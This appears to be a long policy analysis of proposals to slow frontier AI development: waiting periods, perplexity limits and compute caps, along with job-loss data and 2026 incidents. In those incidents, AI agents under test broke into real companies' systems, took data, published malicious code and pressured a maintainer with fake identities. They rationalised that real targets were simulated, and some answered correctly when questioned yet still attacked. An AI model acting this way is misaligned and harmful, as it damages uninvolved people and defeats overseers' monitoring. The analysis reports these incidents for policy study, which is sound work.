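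Its plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators employee-like access, similar to what some bank supervisors have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The evaluators also matter for the later steps because their job includes checking that a company keeps its promises about pace.

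On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and impose a broader duty to pace the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei wants the law to be mainly a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

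The most concrete part is the speed limit, under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on better models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The postponement is a self-imposed training restriction, but the pause on releases is not, since Anthropic can still train and use unreleased models.

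*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to calculate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while they wait. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the 60-day wait would provide only about a third of a year.

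Some critics reject the approach as too timid. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing to 85. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because AI's benefits are large. He also thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, while Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligence safe.

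### OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity

OpenAI would limit how capable the models themselves become, and it needs a measure for that. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model reads a text it has never seen and, before each token, gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

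loss = the average of −ln(p) over all tokens

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI tests how well its models predict internal code that it keeps out of training. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. Perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, which looks small for such a difference in ability.

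Under Pachocki's plan, developers would agree on limits and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They are concerned about humanity losing control over its future. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

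OpenAI had considered enforcement before. In the September essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) called for widely mandated safety standards that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Without such a system, each company would assess the safety of its own work.

Each company would also be using its own scale because, as Kaplan noted in replying for Anthropic, each measures loss on its own code. Even on the same text, scores depend on how a model splits words into tokens. Suppose one model splits a word into two tokens and predicts each with a probability of one half. Its average loss per token is 0.69. Another model that treats the word as a single token and predicts it with a probability of one quarter is exactly as good at predicting the word, but its loss is 1.39. A common test set and a score per character would solve most of this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover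 (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could produce such a test fairly easily.

A bigger problem is that models can become more capable after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but o1 also learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief, using Kaplan's figures, reports that GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities and o1 scores 142.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, hardly differ in perplexity. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have let OpenAI make most of its progress up to late 2025. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that rules built around the scale of pretraining rest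 on an assumption that companies were abandoning.

The limit would have had more effect in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining began improving quickly again. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that capabilities among open-weight models with the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier. If that also holds for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The estimate is very uncertain (the 95% interval is 35% to 75%), and companies under a limit would presumably put more effort into the later stages.

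Kaplan thinks this shift would be dangerous. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, and models that learn by pursuing rewards may learn to pursue them in ways nobody wanted. Pachocki described the same danger in September, saying that enough training towards very hard goals can teach a model with good principles to reason its way around those principles. But Pachocki also had a reason to worry about pretraining, because OpenAI relies on reading the reasoning that its models write down as they work, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down. Both companies may be right, in which case a safe limit would have to cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

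Companies could also manipulate the score. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z because it gives zero probability to any token containing one. A single such token in the test would make the model's perplexity infinite. The model could be extremely capable and still pass, because the limit forbids only perplexity that is too low. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary engineering choices. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they expect improving a flawed standard to be easier than starting with none.

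### A cap on the computing power for research

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* believe the world lacks the tools for pacing. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that the US government could order American companies to slow down now, with almost no preparation. The government could, for example, require them to use a minimum share of their computing power to serve customers, or allow them to use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

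Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, developed the first of these ideas into a detailed plan. The plan would cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to improving capabilities, which includes training stronger models, running experiments on methods, and preparing data. In their illustration, a company that isn't pacing uses 64% of its computing power for this capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. Under pacing, capabilities research falls to 19% and serving customers rises to 51%, while safety research and misuse detection also grow.

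The check would work like a financial audit. A company would log every job on its processors, including who started it and how long it ran. It would sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would verify them. The disclosure could also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as harmless, so that outsiders could judge the sorting. On the plan's website, Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosures into the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later into filings that carry real liability for false statements.

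The companies would have strong reasons to cheat, mainly by mislabelling research or running it on somebody else's processors. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total computing power, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The estimate assumes that an explosion is coming, that the cap takes effect on time, and that companies comply. It also depends on how quickly research slows with less computing power and how much other work accidentally advances capabilities. In a similar calculation in August, Lifland and colleagues assumed that companies spent 5% of their computing power on capabilities and 25% on published safety research, and that the safety research advanced capabilities as much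 as spending another 5% on capabilities would have. Nobody has good measurements of these effects, and Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any single detail of the plan.

A cap on a share also loosens as a company grows. A firm that cut research from 64% to 15% of its computing would be back to its original amount of research computing once its total had grown a little more than fourfold. Larsen and Dean do not present the cap as a solution. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, the harm that concerns them most. They would use the year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement.

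### Existing models and job losses

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would check | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Everything they do now |
| Amodei's waiting period | Research with a new model, for 14 days at Anthropic or 60 to 90 under the proposed law | Embedded evaluators | Use older models for anything, and new ones for other work |
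| OpenAI's limits | Models that predict text better than an agreed level | Not stated | Use existing models and improve them after pretraining |
| AI Futures cap | The share of computing power for improving capabilities | Independent auditors | Use existing models, with more computing power behind them |

None of these proposals would take a model away from anyone who already uses it. A pause prevents harms that need a capability no model has yet, but not harms from models already on sale, which keep spreading during a pause as more firms buy them and find uses for them. The strictest option that Lifland and colleagues discuss would require companies to spend all their computing power on serving users. Capabilities would stop improving, but the supply of AI to customers would increase sharply.

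The 2023 signatories named job losses as a reason to pause, and Amodei lists economic disruption among the risks that call for pacing. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026), white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from employers not hiring people rather than from layoffs.

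The report names AI only as a possible cause. The larger figure depends on a pre-pandemic trend that might not have continued. The timing also counts against AI as the only cause. April 2023 was a month after GPT-4's release, too soon for many employers to have reorganised around it. Interest rates had risen steeply by then, and technology firms were shrinking after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The rest of the economy grew, which rules out a general slump, but higher interest rates hurt technology and finance more than, say, hospitals. AI may well have added to the decline later, particularly for new graduates, which would fit the early signs that Bengio and colleagues reported.

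Any part of the job losses that AI caused came from models that already existed, and a pause beginning in January 2027 would leave all of them in use. Whether the pause would prevent further losses depends on what has kept employers from cutting more jobs.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But a firm that wants to use AI has to redesign its procedures, settle who is responsible for mistakes, and persuade its staff and customers, all of which takes years.

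Suppose they are right, and a firm has models that could do the work of 100 of its office staff but can reorganise only fast enough to replace ten a year. It will not need a better model for a decade, so a two-year pause would not prevent any of the 20 job losses in that time. The pause might speed up the losses if the firm had been waiting for the next model before committing to reorganise, or if, as under the AI Futures cap, developers moved computing power to serving customers and lowered their prices.

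Now suppose that the pace of job losses depends on what models can do. The firm immediately adopts whatever works, and each year's new models can take over ten more jobs. A two-year pause would keep 20 people in work who would otherwise have lost their jobs by its end. Most of those losses would come later, possibly all at once if developers had kept improving their methods during the pause. The pause would partly address the harm by delaying the losses, which would give workers time to retrain and governments time to act.

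Both cases probably occur, in different occupations. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that models could hardly program four years earlier but now write most of the code at leading AI companies. Adoption followed capability closely there, but these companies are also the employers keenest on AI and best at using it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, and on open-ended tasks. Much office work is open-ended. A pause might therefore protect a manager whose job needs abilities that models still lack, but do little for a junior programmer competing with models that already exist.

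Amodei's own proposals for dealing with job losses do not depend on slower training. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), a summary of the June essay, lists better labour market data, wage insurance, tax credits for keeping staff, and long-term income support. But wage insurance normally tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one, and a retention credit rewards employers for keeping existing staff. Neither does much for the people in the November figures, who were never hired. A subsidy for hiring beginners would address that problem better.

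### Rivals, stored-up progress and delayed benefits

The usual objection to slowing down is that rivals would not. Within the United States, a law could bind all the leading companies, which is partly why OpenAI and Anthropic want common rules, though critics suspect that such rules would also protect the companies' own position. Competition from China is harder to address. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese developers learn much from American models and methods. An American slowdown would therefore slow Chinese developers too.

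That argument depends on an uncertain estimate, and it also implies a limit on what a purely American slowdown can achieve. Lifland and colleagues accept that such a slowdown could gain a year or so at most. They add that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign state, so racing ahead could give China a dangerous model soon after an American company built it. It is plausible that some delay might increase the American lead if the companies used it to improve security, and Anthropic says it will use its own delay partly to protect the next model's weights. But the benefit comes from the security work, which a government could require without slowing anything else.

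A second worry is that progress would build up during a pause and arrive suddenly afterwards, which researchers call an overhang. What builds up depends on the rule. Under a perplexity limit, companies would keep discovering better methods that they could not use in pretraining. Under the AI Futures cap, they could switch processors from serving customers back to research within days. A waiting period would leave them with finished models ready for use. In each case, a company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole its methods, could move ahead very quickly.

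Larsen and colleagues concede that nearly every slowdown creates some overhang. They argue that overhang makes matters worse only if the later acceleration does more harm than the extra time did good, and that governments could lift the limits gradually. They would also restrict research on pretraining methods, so that less unused progress accumulates. This is a better answer for loss of control than for jobs, because successful safety research remains useful after a pause ends. If employers merely postpone replacing people for a year, workers then face the same losses in a shorter time, unless someone has used the year to prepare.

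Slower training would also delay benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei gives this as a personal reason for urgency about medical research. Pachocki considers defence the best argument for continuing quickly, since people will need powerful AI to protect computer systems from other AI, but warns against letting this need become an excuse for recklessness. Supporters of pacing reply that existing models would stay available for medical research and defence, and that developers could use them much better.

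How much harm a delay would do again depends on the speed of adoption. If hospitals and regulators take years to make use of a new capability, a two-year pause harms patients relatively little, because even without it they would still be waiting for the benefits of earlier models. Slow adoption also makes a pause ineffective against job losses. Anyone who expects a pause to save many jobs should therefore expect it to delay many benefits too, at least where the same kinds of models cause both the job losses and the benefits.

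## AI agents that broke into real systems during tests

The attack on Hugging Face that helped persuade Amodei to support slower training was one of several break-ins in 2026 by AI agents under test. Developers test how well a model can hack to learn what safeguards it needs. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. Testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking in the public product to measure everything the model can do. These tests are safe only if the agent can't do harm on anyone else's computers.

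### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face case on 21 July. According to Fortune (2026), the test environment had no direct internet access, but two models, one of them unreleased, used a previously unknown flaw to get out. They crossed OpenAI's corporate network to reach the internet and then gained access to Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials.

Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, it reported three break-ins, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, it found another, from January, among runs that the first search had missed. On 9 September, Anthropic reported that a later search of about 481 million records had found no others as serious.

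One outside supplier, Irregular, had built all four tests. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

| Claude model | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four runs | Took credentials, reached several hundred rows of live data and deleted records |
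| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package in a public repository | 15 real systems ran it, and the model entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the company was real |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task | No more severe than the others, on a preliminary assessment |

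None of this was catastrophic, but it was easy for the victims to miss. The two companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

The UK's AISI had a similar problem in its own tests, although it had given the agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

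Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that Meta's test, like Anthropic's, was accidentally connected to the internet.

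### What the developers and the institute concluded

In July Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The agents had been given false information about their surroundings, and in their written reasoning they repeatedly described real systems as part of the exercise. By September Anthropic had withdrawn that judgement. It admitted it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blamed the models' bias towards reading evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue the task, and their willingness to risk harm to finish it.

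Mythos 5 is the clearest example. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that the setting was staged, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

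AISI tried something similar with its own case. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, resumed the attack in a simulation with no internet connection. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of their work so far, and the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample that included all 16. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Adding a further section with an instruction not to attack stopped the attack in 22 of 25 samples.

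The replays suggest that the false briefing was not the only cause. They also show a problem with certifying a model by questioning it, since Mythos 5 answered well when asked about certain conduct but then engaged in it.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 did so in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly noted in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated.

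Newer Claude models clearly did better, but the reason is in dispute. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests improved training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. The possibility that its conduct was being tested appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, and much more often in the newer models' reasoning. Anthropic's own replication was less reassuring, with Mythos 5 taking a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still doing so about 30% of the time.

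### Whether a limit on training would have helped

Training restrictions are better suited to these harms than to most others in the incident records. The agents ran on some of the strongest models of their time, and the damage depended on their ability to work alone for many hours (10 to 34 in Anthropic's runs). A weaker agent might have been just as reckless but made no progress. Järviniemi and colleagues report that when Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, their stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. More capable models with the same tendencies would overcome more of those obstacles.

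Capability isn't the whole cause, though. In a separate analysis of cheating in hacking tests, AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides some direct evidence of this. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed reinforcement-learning environments, or practice tasks, all of which let a model score well by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to a degree that Anthropic's public models did not. The experiment shows that flawed practice tasks can produce such conduct, but it doesn't establish that they caused the incidents. Anthropic's September investigation found no single root cause.

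The kind of training restriction therefore matters. A halt before January 2026 at a level below Opus 4.6 would have prevented all four Anthropic incidents. A halt beginning now would still let companies test Mythos 5, which already exists. A condition on how developers train, such as an independent check of the practice tasks, would address the fault in the models more directly. Anthropic imposed something like this on itself in April, when it froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. The incidents involving Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 show that such checks guarantee little, although Anthropic suspects that they prevented worse incidents.

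Slower progress might also have given AISI and Anthropic more time to keep their precautions up to date. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic was producing practice tasks faster than its systems could vet them. Both organisations fell behind even though they had staff who knew about the dangers.

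A training restriction would address these harms if it stopped the models from becoming so capable or corrected how they learned to pursue a task. The existing compute thresholds do much less to address them. Opus 4.7, which caused what Anthropic called the most serious impact in July, may well have been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Even the duties that apply above that threshold would not have required anyone to disconnect a test from the internet.

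A deployment licence would not have prevented most of these cases, because the harm happened before release, during tests that help a company decide whether and how to release a model. The UK case is slightly different because selected customers already had Mythos 5 in June. But a licence would have helped there only if the regulator had found the fault first, and Anthropic says it saw no warning of misconduct this severe in its own checks before release.

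### Powers to review, block and shut down

Most of the federal proposals in the United States concern release or emergencies, and they were not written mainly for accidents in testing.

Senate negotiators were drafting the broadest of these proposals in September 2026. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers of the most advanced models would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of the negotiators, wants any agreement to make developers work with government experts who test models. The negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing about who would run the tests.

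The power to block release would not have prevented a break-in by an unreleased model. The duty to design for safety might apply before release, depending on how the bill defines a product and when the duty begins. But that duty concerns catastrophic risk, and the theft of a few hundred rows of data falls well short of that.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and found more unauthorised attacks in simulation than with earlier OpenAI models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI tests models by agreement and could not have stopped the release. A regulator with the power to stop it would still have faced a hard choice, because AISI had turned off the filters that are supposed to block such attacks in the public version.

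Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on 23 July that would require the most powerful AI models to have an off switch. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. The maximum penalties would be $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day for disobeying an order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would later write rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers, and these could include internal models and tests.

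The bill's greater weakness is timing. An order to shut down an agent is no use when nobody knows that the agent is attacking anyone, and Anthropic discovered its January incident only in August, after the runs had ended. AISI had stopped all its tests within an hour of the first alert, and an order from a government department would hardly have been quicker. The bill makes more sense for an agent that keeps running after its developer has lost control of it.

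The federal government has already interrupted access to released models under existing law. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Roll Call reports that the department lifted the controls later that month. AISI's agents began their unauthorised actions with Mythos 5 on 25 July.

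The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. An auditor of internal controls could ask how a company seals its tests off from real systems and who monitors them. The commitments therefore address the problem more directly than a power over releases does, but they are voluntary, and their effect depends largely on whether the standards mention testing, including tests by suppliers such as Irregular.

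Amodei's proposed federal law and California's SB 53 both address internal use, but neither ensures that a particular test environment is secure.

Any law that requires more testing also creates more opportunities for this kind of accident. The organisation that exposed a software maintainer to Mythos 5 was a government institute doing the sort of work that a law requiring review before release would make compulsory. Such a law would have to set standards for testers as well as developers.

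### The EU's exemption for research

The European Commission has asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's October article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

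The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that enters a real company's database has left the simulation, so the Commission could argue that the exemption does not apply. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the law. Anthropic intended to run a simulation, and its agent had access to the real internet by mistake. On a literal reading, a company might escape the Act because its test went wrong, which would be an odd result.

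The exemption covers activity before a model goes on the market, so it offers less protection for tests of a model that European customers can already use. If the Commission loses the argument over unreleased models, the AI Act will not cover incidents in which those models caused the harm, however serious the intrusion.

### Securing the tests instead

A less burdensome remedy would regulate the tests and leave training alone. Martin thinks the incidents had different technical causes, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents properly. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Its new monitors, which block an action before it takes effect, catch the same behaviour reliably in trials. The filters on the public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in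 depth.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to cut off internet access by default and verify this before each evaluation, make sure the exercise has a legitimate solution, state which targets are off limits, and watch the agent while it runs. The requirement for a legitimate solution addresses a problem in the UK tests, where some instructions put the intended route off limits by mistake. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. But AISI also saw unauthorised conduct in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

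Legislators could make rules like these compulsory for anyone who tests a hacking agent without its usual filters, whatever the model's size. This would have addressed the Anthropic, Meta and UK cases while interfering very little with research. It would only partly address the OpenAI case, where the agents found a flaw that nobody knew about in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Better monitoring might have stopped them on the way out, but testers can't confirm that a system has no unknown flaws, and stronger models will presumably find more of them.

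Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic tried a monitor that reads agents' reasoning after the event, but it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. AISI (2026) sensibly concludes that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

Securing tests does less to prevent harm from agents doing real work, because many of them need internet access. Anthropic thinks this misconduct is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to attack anything, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The agents that probed Epoch AI's website in October, three months after the first disclosures, were also part of a trial, but they ran on publicly available models. Mandatory standards and inspections for test sites would probably have prevented most of the recorded damage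 at a far lower cost than a pause. The argument for restricting training rests more on what Mythos 5 did in the replays after the researchers told it that its target was a real person.

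## Hacking skill and its spread from frontier models to cheaper ones

Three months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic announced a model it considered too good at hacking to offer to the public. In this case the worry was deliberate misuse. People who had never been able to break into a bank or a hospital might be able to with the model's help.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch statement of 7 April, reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching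 the problem.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 large companies and foundations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls this differential access because defenders get the capability first.

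### A jump in building exploits

An attacker has to be able to find a weakness in the software and then build an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of the weakness. Anthropic's testers worried more about the exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could turn weaknesses into the building blocks of an attack and then combine those blocks into a complete attack.

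Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of them on exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics who had thought the two models equal were relying on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests so easy for both models that neither could score much higher. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

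The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 large organisations, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE says some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited code library that people had already scanned with several AI tools.

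The security expert Bruce Schneier probably goes too far when he flatly denies, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, though it may also have searched harder. Epoch AI thinks the improvement is mainly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, which saves human reviewers a lot of time.

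A training restriction would have done something to limit the exploits, since only the strongest models could build them reliably. It would have done much less to limit the search for flaws, which weaker models already did well. A legislature also could not easily have banned the hacking skill alone. Anthropic attributes that skill to the model's general ability to program and reason, so a rule that prevented it would have had to limit those abilities too.

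### Two months of restricted access

On 22 May Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) stated that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such a model. On 9 June, 63 days after Glasswing launched, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Selected customers could use Mythos 5, which was slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview.

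Researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards that same month. In October Anthropic reorganised access for security professionals into three tiers, with fewer filters for those who qualify.

Glasswing restricted model releases by only one company, Anthropic. Anthropic and its rivals kept training models throughout, so how long the restriction could keep Mythos-level hacking scarce depended on how soon someone else could build a similar model.

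### How fast the compute requirement falls

Better methods reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. To estimate how quickly, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models on one scale of capability and used this relation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. For a fixed capability, ln(training compute) can then fall by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 a year, so the compute can fall by a factor of e^1.77, or about six, each year.

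If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, the time it takes to fall from one amount of compute to another is

years = ln(old amount / new amount) / ln(r)

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls sixfold each year (r = 6), it falls tenfold in ln(10) / ln(6) = 1.29 years. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train in December 2026 would take 10^25 after about 15 months, in March 2028, and 10^24 after about 31 months, in the summer of 2029. Even the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty would by then allow a model as capable as today's 10^26 FLOP models, which helps explain why MIRI would also ban research into better methods.

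The factor of six is very uncertain. Estimates across the three Llama families range from 1, meaning no fall, to 50. Including only the models with the most efficient methods gives a central figure of nine. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects lower estimates, including Amodei's 2025 guess of about four and a figure of about three from Gundlach and colleagues, who studied open models and corrected for cheaper hardware.

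| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the estimate | From 10^26 to 10^25 | From 10^26 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 25 months | 50 months |
| 4-fold | Amodei | 20 months | 40 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 15 months | 31 months |
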